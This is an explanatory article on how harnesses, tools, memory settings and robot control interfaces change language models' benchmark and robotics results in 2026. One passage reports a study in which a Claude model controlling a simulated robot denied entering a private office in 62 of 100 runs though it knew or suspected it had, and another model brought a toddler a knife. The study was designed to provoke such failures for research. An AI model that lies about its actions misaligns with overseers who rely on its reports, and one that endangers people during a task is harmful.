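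All this equipment helped Fable 5.1 answer about 100 more of the 2,500 questions correctly. Moving to the next version of the model helped more. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists only scores with tools, gives 65.6% for Fable 5.1 and 74.2% for Fable 5.2. That gain of 8.6 points is about twice what tools added to Fable 5.1. The longer history counts even more against the strong claim. When Phan and colleagues published the exam in January 2025, every model they tested scored below 10% without tools. Twenty months later, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without them. On this exam, then, most of the improvement came from the bare model, including its training to reason before it answers.

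But the exam favours bare models, because its writers chose self-contained questions that a quick web search wouldn't answer. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes, or what a court decided last week, will get far more from search than these scores suggest.

DeepSeek's model gained much more from tools than Anthropic's did. It was 18.2 points behind Fable 5.1 without them and 5 points behind with them. Tools may help a weaker model more because it has more gaps to fill. But DeepSeek doesn't describe its tools in detail, and its safeguards against finding the exam's answers online may have been looser than Anthropic's, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable.

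### Reading charts

Chartography, a test from the data company Surge AI, shows a much larger effect. It has 100 tasks on specialised charts such as contour maps, wind roses and medical survival curves. The model always gets the whole chart in its prompt. With tools, it also gets the image as a file, standard software libraries and a way to crop the picture, and its score roughly doubles or more. A bare model can therefore do badly even when its prompt contains all the information it needs. The pattern is similar for ordinary documents. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities*, Fable 5 had a strict pass rate of 29.8% on a set of prompts about real PDF files, but scored 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. The higher figures may include partial credit, which would make the true gain smaller.

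A newer model can make up much of this difference without tools. On Anthropic's product page, the score for reading charts without tools rises from 44.8% for Fable 5.1 to 73.4% for Fable 5.2, which came out ten weeks later. That closes more than two-thirds of the gap to the 86.2% that Fable 5.1 reached with tools. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 72.5% without tools and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71.0%. A score without tools describes one model at one time, and chart reading may soon be a task where a harness adds little.

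### Mathematics

ArXivMath takes research-level problems from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. It grades only the final answer, and a correct answer is weaker evidence of ability than a correct proof. The June 2026 set has 49 problems, so the 2.6 points that Mythos 5.1 gained from tools amount to a little over one problem. Models differed by more than that, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 86.7% without tools and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scoring 66.0%. Anthropic warns that some of the June abstracts may have been in Mythos 5.1's training data, which would raise its score with and without tools and could hide some of the tools' benefit.

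Even so, a single call can now answer most questions of this kind, which mathematicians had only just settled. Some mathematical work still needs a harness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing these models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means they rewrote a proof known since the 1990s in a language that a computer can check line by line. Only the checking program can confirm that such a rewrite is complete, and a bare model can't run that program. The two results involve different tasks, so they don't measure how much the harness contributed. They suggest that a bare model is better suited to finding an answer than to producing very long work in which every line has to be right.

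### How often do models guess?

Another problem with asking a bare model for facts is that a wrong answer usually reads just like a right one. The model is more useful if it declines to answer when it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with difficult factual questions and no access to search. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most tests encourage guessing because they score a wrong answer no lower than a blank. Its own test subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero points for declining. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

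In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a model's overall score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. Its guess rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the percentage of the questions it didn't answer correctly that it answered wrongly instead of declining. In the autumn 2026 results, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an overall score of 43. It therefore answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%, so its guess rate was about 73% (24 out of 33). About a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. GPT-6 Astra answered fewer questions correctly but had a slightly higher overall score, 44, because it also gave fewer wrong answers.

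The three lowest guess rates in Artificial Analysis' autumn results are 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B, compared with about 73% for Fable 5.1. The rate means little without the accuracy figure, because a model that declined every question would have a guess rate of zero and be useless. MiniCPM5-1B, for example, is a tiny model whose accuracy is far below that of the most accurate models.

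A low guess rate also matters once the model has a search tool. If the harness lets the model decide when to search, a model that tends to answer from memory may never search, so it can remain as unreliable as it was without the tool.

### Is a chatbot a bare model?

*What Is a Harness?* (2026) observes that hundreds of millions of people use AI by typing a question into a box and getting an answer. It calls this picture of AI incomplete but not wrong. These people's experience is the obvious objection to the strong claim, since they evidently find single replies useful and most have never run an agent.

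One reply is that people who use chat products aren't using a bare model. Rift Dispatch describes chat as the lowest level of harness, "light but real", because a chat product remembers its users and can search. The programmer Simon Willison notes that since September 2025 every conversation on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, has had its own sealed computing environment, where the model can run code, install software and copy whole projects from GitHub. A model's standing instructions, called its system prompt, can also be very long. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to a copy of Fable 5.2's system prompt that runs to 950,000 characters.

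This reply is fair up to a point, since the popularity of a chat product doesn't show how useful a bare model is. But a product can have search, memory and a code environment without using any of them for a particular message. If someone pastes in a letter and asks for it in French, a single call to the same model would produce much the same translation. McAteer's own example also counts against him, because the ChatGPT of 2022 gave its model little more than the conversation history, and it was the product that made language models popular.

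Defenders of the strong claim can add that the person who reads the reply and acts on it is doing the harness's work. But if any reader counts as part of the harness, the claim is also true of books and maps, and so is not specific to language models. The amount of work left to the person is a better guide to how useful the model is on its own. Someone who asks for an explanation only has to read it, while someone who asks for a program may have to paste and test code a dozen times, which a harness would do for them. *Agent harnesses*, a handbook entry from the software company Modular, makes a similarly limited case that harnesses leave the model's capability unchanged but give it information about its surroundings, so that it can do useful work safely and repeatedly.

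Some uses of single calls don't need a person to read each reply. Mowshowitz passes on Anthropic's advice to use its small model, Haiku 5.5, for simple, high-volume work such as classification, routing and extraction. A shop might send the model each customer's email with a list of departments and get back one word, such as "refunds". A few lines of ordinary code then forward the email. The model needs no tools or memory for this, and it can handle thousands of emails a day with one call for each.

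## How do sensors and control interfaces change what a model can do with a robot?

Whoever builds a harness for a robot has more to decide than for a text task, including which cameras and readings reach the model, how often these arrive, and whether the model sets the force of one motor or tells a trained walking program to turn left. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) varied these choices across a dozen models and several robot bodies. They concluded that a model's score depends as much on the body and the control interface (the level at which the model commands the body) as on the model itself.

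### Bodies and control interfaces

The simplest bodies were toys. One was a pendulum that the model had to balance upside down, another was a hopping machine, and the third was TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game that the researchers invented so that no model could have met it in training. The larger bodies were the Unitree Go2, a robot dog with 12 joints, the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29, and the Franka Panda, an arm fixed in place in a simulated kitchen. Apart from some informal runs on a physical Go2, everything took place in simulation. The models used four control interfaces:

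- In direct control, the model chooses every low-level action itself, such as the torque on each joint or the next small movement of the gripper.
- In code control, the model writes a Python function that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and the function then runs on its own.
- In reinforcement learning, the model sets up a training run in which a small neural network learns to move the body by trial and error. The model writes the reward, designs the network and sets the schedule.
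- In policy control, a neural network that other people have already trained moves the joints, and the model gives it higher-level commands. Roboticists call such a network a policy.

Direct control of a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models sent one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the robot would have fallen before the second command arrived. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while a model worked out its next action. Their direct-control scores for legged robots estimate what these models could do if they were 200 to 400 times faster. Pausing was unnecessary for the arm, which stays in place between commands.

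On a real robot, developers usually handle a model's slow replies by putting a faster program between the model and the motors. In a pilot test in *VICTR* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that program. The program sent target positions to two robot arms 30 times a second and enforced safety stops, while Astra planned one to three seconds of movement at a time. The faster program can also be a trained network. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) cites Figure AI's Helix, in which a slow vision-language model guides a policy that runs 200 times a second.

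### Results by interface

| Body | Task | Control interface | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 40 kitchen tasks | Direct | Success in 0 to 5.5% of attempts |
| Arm | The same 40 tasks | Policy control | Far more success for every model, but less than the policy had alone |
| Robot dog | Balancing, standing up | Direct | Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but could not stand it up |
| Robot dog | Balancing | Code | The best models balanced it for nearly two seconds |
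| Robot dog | Eleven navigation tasks | Policy control | Best score 54 out of 100 |
| Humanoid | Standing up from a collapse | Direct, code or reinforcement learning | No model succeeded even once |

The comparison is clearest for the arm, because the models attempted the same tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, through two interfaces. Under direct control, a model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and replied with seven numbers that moved the gripper. Newer models reached and grasped the right object more often, but an error at any later stage could still make the attempt fail. The best of them, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the task in 5.5% of its attempts.

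The rows for the robot dog are harder to compare. A trained walking policy keeps the dog upright, so a model that uses one only has to navigate. Part of the improvement comes from this easier job, though a company deploying the robot would also make the model's job easier in this way.

Code control worked well for the dog because balance depends on many small corrections, and a short function can make them far faster than a model can. Training a policy from scratch requires a model to get even more right, and on the toy problems nearly every model did worse training a policy than writing a controller. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the only model that consistently trained a competent policy for TwinFlipper, though it did poorly at the game through the other interfaces.

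Higher-level commands don't always help. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a harness for GPT-6 Astra piece by piece on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The model named a target position for a gripper, and ordinary planning software worked out how to move the joints. The agent scored 38.0 out of 100 with plain target positions and 34.6 when it chose from a set of named operations instead. A trained walking policy gives the model an ability it lacks, but the planning software on RoboDojo already handled the joints, so the named operations added little.

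### Supervising a trained policy

For policy control of the arm, Berman and colleagues used MolmoAct, a vision-language-action policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. At each step MolmoAct proposed a movement, which the language model could accept, change or replace. MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the language models supervising it.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often each model forwarded the proposed movement with all seven numbers unchanged. On the 40 standard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did this most often. GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 and Mythos Preview changed the movement more often. Mythos Preview was the strongest model in most of the study, but it did worse here than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it replaced movements that would have worked. When a policy can already do a task, overriding it can't raise the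 success rate and may well lower it.

A model would do well on those tasks just by accepting every proposal, so the researchers added three similar tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted its proposals about as often as before, which suggests that they weren't assessing them. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer. They had become better at recognising a failing policy, though they often couldn't correct the failure, and only Mythos Preview completed a significant share of the new tasks. Several models beat MolmoAct on these tasks, but because MolmoAct never succeeded, that required only an occasional success, and each model made just 36 attempts.

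By October 2026, a newer model could improve on a policy more generally. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 26 simulated household, shop and factory tasks, both alone and with each of two trained policies.

| | Policy alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the policy π₀.₅ | 41.4% | 46.7% | 53.0% |
| With the policy InternW0-Δ | 49.2% | 46.7% | 56.0% |

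Each combination did better than either of its parts and used less than half as many tokens per success as Astra alone. Both the model and the interface differed from Anthropic's. Astra handed control to the policy for a set number of steps and then looked at the result, rather than judging every movement. This gave it fewer chances to spoil a movement that was going well.

The combination still failed at some tasks that Astra or the policy could do alone. Astra relied on the policy for most steps even in tasks where the policy rarely succeeded. When Astra took back control, it often failed to keep hold of an object the policy had picked up, and the robot dropped it. The harness also limited the combination by always giving the policy the instruction for the whole task. If Astra decided that the next step was to open a drawer, it couldn't ask the policy to do only that step. Neither Astra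 nor the policy was good at precise work in which objects touch, such as fitting components together. Working alone, Astra succeeded in 11.3% of attempts at such tasks.

### Which information was missing?

Berman and colleagues also kept the controls fixed and changed what the models could see. For the arm, the most useful addition was a cursor, a red X on the gripper camera's image. A model could move the X to find out what object was under it and how far away the object was. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts across ten tasks without the cursor and in 16 of 50 with it. For the robot dog, which had to steer through mazes and arenas, the researchers added a "compass" that gave its heading in degrees as a line of text. This helped every model in every configuration.

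Extra pictures helped much less. Depth maps, which show the distance to every point as a colour, made little difference with the arm and slightly hurt the stronger models' performance with the dog. Overlays that outlined and labelled each object also made little difference. A camera behind and above the dog raised Mythos Preview's navigation score by 10.7 points and Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. The camera helped in tasks where a model had to track its own position, but usually hurt performance when the model needed the view ahead, for example to notice that it had not turned far enough.

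The models could usually recognise the objects in front of them, but they could not reliably tell where the gripper was relative to an object, or which way the dog was facing. A depth map contains the distance to the plate, but the model has to find the plate in a second picture and convert a shade into a length. The cursor gives that distance directly. Most models could not make up for missing spatial information by thinking longer, although Mythos Preview's navigation score ranged from 40.2 to 54.1 depending on its reasoning setting.

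A model's performance with a robot also depends on how well it reads images. When the researchers replaced the camera image with a description written by Gemini 3.1, older Claude models improved, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The image evidently gave the newer models useful details that the description left out.

This may be why depth proved more valuable a few months later. In the RoboDojo experiments of Wang and colleagues, depth images cut the number of times GPT-6 Astra's gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 episodes. The overall score rose from 39.8 to 42.4, even though another program had guessed the depth from ordinary images and was off by tens of centimetres. With exact depth from the simulator, the score was 46.0. The largest gain came from also letting the model run code that calculated an object's position from its place in the image, which brought the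 score with guessed depth to 50.3. Like the cursor, this code replaces a visual estimate with a number. Wang and colleagues removed the limit of 100 decisions per episode at the same time, which may explain part of the gain.

How often a model receives new images also affects how well it controls a robot. In the original RoboDojo harness, the arm completed each planned movement before the model received a new image. When the planning software occasionally produced a bad plan, the arm swung across the table with nothing to stop it. Wang and colleagues stopped every movement after 20 control steps, about 0.8 seconds, and gave the model a new image. The overall score rose from 34.7 to 38.0, and the score on precision tasks rose from 9.4 to 25.0, close to that of the best specialised policy at the time. Earlier tests had found Astra weak at precise work, and much of that weakness came from the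 harness.

Models also get information from a robot's reports on its own movements. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news article on a simulated robot competition, describes a test in which the organisers removed the message that told a model how far its last movement had missed. Success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of decisions per task rose from 16.7 to 35.6. In another case, a model had a problem that no sensor would fix. It recognised a cooking pot but picked it up awkwardly until the prompt told it to hold the handles.

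### How much of the past does a robot agent need?

Berman and colleagues shortened the history that models received during the kitchen tasks. They kept the first ten turns and the last six or twelve. The early turns stayed because models that lost the first turn forgot the basic conventions and repeated themselves. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse with the shorter history. Some weaker models improved, perhaps because it reduced context rot, in which old material in a long prompt makes a model less accurate. The models seemed to rely mainly on their most recent steps.

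Other experiments found that history did help. The original RoboDojo harness kept images from only the last two observations. When Wang and colleagues moved the agent into OpenAI's Codex and kept every image, its score rose from 29.7 to 34.7. Moving it to Codex alone brought no gain. An old image can show an object that the arm now hides. In the RoboColiseum test, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts with its history but in only two without it. In the two failures, it picked up the block and then kept trying the same placement. These results would be consistent if an agent needs to see its last several attempts but seldom anything older. However, they come from different models and tasks, and the RoboColiseum test used only four layouts.

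Practice helped the models with short routes. In one navigation task, a model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to give a robot dog all its commands in advance, without a camera. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, and other models did well after several. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 reached the end, even after twenty practice runs. The models had learned one sequence of moves but had not become better at planning a route.

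### On physical robots

The runs with the real robot dog were too few for statistics, but the failures resemble those in simulation. In one task the dog started about 7.5 metres from an overturned table marked with a blue X, facing away from it. Many models stopped the dog more than a metre short of the table. With some older models, the dog drifted to one side while the model reported that it was getting closer. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, sent the dog towards a reflection of the table in a glass door until the researchers stopped it.

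A visual aid could also mislead. With a crosshair at the centre of the camera image, Opus 4.6 detected that a hallway was drifting left in the image and corrected its heading. In another run, it saw a small bin to the left of the crosshair and concluded that the way was clear. The bin was directly in front of the robot dog, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model completed a loop of the office corridors with any harness the researchers tried. Models walked past openings or wrongly concluded that they had turned a corner.

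Claude was already very good at the software side of the same robot, so the difficulty lay in steering by sight. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated an August 2025 experiment in which Anthropic employees had to get a robot dog working and carry out tasks with it. The Claude model of that time couldn't connect to the dog by itself. Less than a year later, Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks the people had completed.

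A harness can keep track of places for the model. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a physical G1 humanoid through a small library of skills, including walking to a place, picking things up and opening drawers. The harness also stored images of what the robot had seen and where. In a kitchen that was new to it, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons, and used the stored images to find medicine that was out of view. These are demonstrations of two tasks, so they show that the approach can work but not how often it does.

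A model that misreads its surroundings can behave worse, as well as fail more often. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, put five Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then as the controller of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. When controlling the robot, Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers attribute much of the change to models not understanding their surroundings. Misunderstanding explains less about the 62 of 100 runs in which Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these aren't everyday rates.

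### Newer models and robot code

Robot scores rose quickly in the autumn of 2026, in some cases because the models improved. The robotics company XDOF tests models on two-armed physical robots with 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

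Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test of ten tasks with a simulated G1, the humanoid that no model could get to stand up in July. The models worked in coding-agent harnesses, where they wrote and ran programs that moved the robot, so the interface was closest to code control. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

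GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Handling household objects was much harder. Across 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher and no laundry in the washing machine. None of the ten tasks tested standing up from the floor, which models failed to do in July, so the test doesn't show whether they can do it now.

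Practice helps only if a model can work out what went wrong. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote programs for simulated robot arms, watched them run and repaired them. Four agents began with success rates of 43% to 45%. After two rounds of the same kind of feedback, Claude Opus 5 had reached 74% and Fable 5.1 64%, while GPT-6 Astra was at 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 46%. The models that improved most wrote more new code, while the others mostly recombined the skills they had been given. Astra gained little here but did very well when it controlled arms step by step, so a ranking of models for robotics depends on the interface.

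The form of the feedback mattered too. In a separate comparison, the agent's first programs succeeded 3% of the time. Its revised programs succeeded 25% of the time when it learned only how each episode ended, 36% when it received a report on every motion, and 52% when it received a report on every meaningful step, such as locating or grasping an object. In one task, the robot kept failing to hang up a wrench because it had misjudged where the wrench's ring was. An agent that knew only the final outcome repeatedly rewrote the last reaching movement. The report on each step showed the earlier error, and success on that task rose from 7% to 90%. In a syringe-packing task, however, the agent did better with the outcome alone, succeeding 90% of the time compared with 50% with step reports.

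Chen and colleagues found the same problem with positions. The coordinates of every object contained all the information an agent needed, but agents often failed to work out where one object was relative to another unless the harness provided this explicitly.

Agents increasingly control robots through code, so programming skill should carry over. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their coding scores and their robot scores. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 do better with robots than their coding scores predict. Playground suspects that AI labs have begun to train models for robot use, but its data can't confirm this. The two models now rank above every specialised robot policy in Playground's index. But on the hardest physical tasks, the best language model fully completes only about one in ten,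 and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in tokens.

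## How does memory between steps change an agent's results?

Keeping more history helped some of the robot agents and made little difference to others. In games and programming, the effect can be much larger. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% with another. The two harnesses differed mainly in what they carried over from one move to the next.

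### What a harness can keep

A harness can include the model's visible replies in the next prompt, along with commands and their results, and the model may use those replies to leave notes for later steps.

Private reasoning is easier to lose. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company trains its models to write reasoning messages before each reply or tool call. These contain the plans and guesses behind an action. ChatGPT and Codex keep them in the conversation history, but another developer's harness for the same model may not, which leaves the model with a record of what it did without the reasons.

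Suppose an agent discovers at step 3 that a button rotates a block, and the history outgrows the context window at step 60. Truncation deletes the early messages, including step 3, regardless of their importance. The agent then has to rediscover what the button does, unless it mentioned this in a later message. With compaction, the summary will probably include the rule about the button but may omit the exact position of each block, and any mistake in the summary carries over into later steps. A file on disk survives both truncation and compaction, but it helps only if the agent wrote the rule down and later opens the file.

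### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 puzzle games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts, so slow thinking carries no penalty. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first encounter. It published 25 games as a demonstration. The other 110 are harder, and it keeps them private or semi-private.

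An agent that finishes a level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful human takes. Credit for beating the human number is capped. If *h* is 10, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more, and the last level of a five-level game counts five times as much as the first. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. An agent that forgets a rule and has to test it again uses more actions, and squaring the ratio magnifies the effect on its score.

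When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Foundation first looked for the cause in the models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two models that had also scored below 1%. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then applied the same idea to the second level and never recovered. GPT-5.5 sometimes described the right rule but didn't commit to it. It kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, with comparisons to Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

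### OpenAI's two settings

In July, OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The low score puzzled the company because the same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its engineers read the attempts and found two causes in the official harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still received its past moves with brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. GPT-5.5's tendency to reopen settled questions would be expected under these conditions, though ARC Prize had attributed it to a weakness in the model.

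Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only 42 screens. ARC Prize's paper mentions a level that takes people about 50 actions. An agent as efficient as a person would have lost the start of that level before reaching the end.

OpenAI then ran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, as it does in its own products. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

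OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, which shows a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't show that it beat Claude Opus 5. The news site The Decoder reported it under the headline *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, but the two models' scores come from different sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the official harness on the semi-private games, which are harder. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol also did much better on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

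### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

ARC Prize soon found an even larger effect in its own tests. For *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, it ran the new model on the semi-private games with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra were compaction and retained reasoning. The harness passes these back to the model in a form that ARC Prize can't read.

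| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, which kept the model's earlier reasoning and history available, the amount of reasoning before each move made little difference, and the score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. In the Standard harness, where the model had to reconstruct the game from its notes, more reasoning helped a great deal, and the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The best Provider Adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run. In the cases that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used about half as many tokens and was 3.66 times faster.

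Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning (the table's bottom row) as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. A model without private reasoning may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. The same row suggests that retained reasoning explains only part of the Provider Adapter's gain. If the setting really turns private reasoning off, there was almost none to retain, and most of the 61.5 points that the Provider Adapter added must have come from how it handles the rest of the history.

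Astra's notes were unusually compact. It invented a shorthand for each game. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes listed the screen positions of the controls or a sequence of moves still to make. Astra may have done so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol without the memory features partly because it was good at choosing what to write down.

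### Results from the autumn

By November, several models had nearly perfect scores with the Provider Adapter, and scores in the Standard harness had also risen. The Standard harness figures below come from ARC Prize and from a news report, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*. The higher score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. The scores listed there for the other three models match their Provider Adapter results, so Fable 5.2's score was probably also achieved with the Provider Adapter.

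| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads by 10.9 points in the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2.3 with the Provider Adapter. Comparing scores from different harnesses is also misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, did this when they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the Standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a large improvement for two months.

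### Which harness should a benchmark use?

OpenAI argues that benchmarks should use the same settings as ChatGPT and Codex, because any test measures the harness as well as the model. OpenAI benefits from this rule because it raises OpenAI's scores, and the company's advice to testers amounts to using its newest interface.

ARC Prize deliberately kept its harness simple because, its paper argues, a general intelligence should handle a new task without help built for that task. In the paper's example, a specially engineered harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness contained a strategy that worked for the first game, so the higher score reflected its builders' ingenuity.

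That is a good reason to exclude harnesses that contain ideas about the games, but retained reasoning and compaction contain no such ideas. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made the same distinction in his reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he accepted general settings that any customer can use and that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

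The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's position on this point. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad or code, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A model is at a disadvantage to them if its harness deletes its reasoning after each move.

One reason to use the Standard harness is that it gives every company's model the same conditions. Another is ARC Prize's belief that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with only its own notes. The rise from 7.8% to 81.2% between July and November shows that models can get better at this. Since September the Foundation has reported both scores. It had predicted in its paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would become part of the companies' own services, as step-by-step prompting became part of OpenAI's o1 model. Developers can already switch on retained reasoning and compaction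 as settings.

### A memory bug in Claude Code

A model's results improved when OpenAI restored its memory. A few months earlier, Anthropic had accidentally removed some of Claude's memory. On 26 March 2026 it changed Claude Code, its programming harness, to delete old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, so that the session would resume faster. The deletion was meant to happen once, but because of a bug it happened at every turn for the rest of the session and left only the most recent reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

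Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Code reviews and automated tests had not caught it, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. It had not affected the company's API, through which other developers use the same models, so the fault was in the harness. The company does not report how much damage this bug alone did, and complaints that spring had two other causes. Claude Code's default reasoning effort was lower from 4 March to 7 April, and from 16 to 20 April its system prompt told the model to keep its messages very short. That instruction lowered results on one evaluation by 3%.

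### Context rot

A context window of a million tokens lets an agent keep everything from earlier steps in many tasks. But models can become less accurate as their input grows, well before the window is full, a problem known as context rot. The term comes from Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software and so benefits from doubts about long prompts. According to hamel.dev's *P6*, an annotated talk on the research, Chroma tested 18 leading models in 2025 and found that longer inputs made them significantly less reliable. Chroma also criticised the usual test of long prompts, in which a model must find one planted sentence. Models can often pass it by matching words, so it is a poor measure of how well they do harder work such as summarising.

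Agents face an added difficulty because most of their context is a record of their own attempts. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, gave four open models questions that required long searches. As the history grew, the models more often gave up or gave a wrong answer they had not been able to confirm, long before their context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens were full. Difficult questions require longer searches, so some decline would appear even if length did no harm. But when the models failed on questions they usually got right, they often failed in this way too. Among searches of similar length, those with more fruitless steps were also more likely to end this way.

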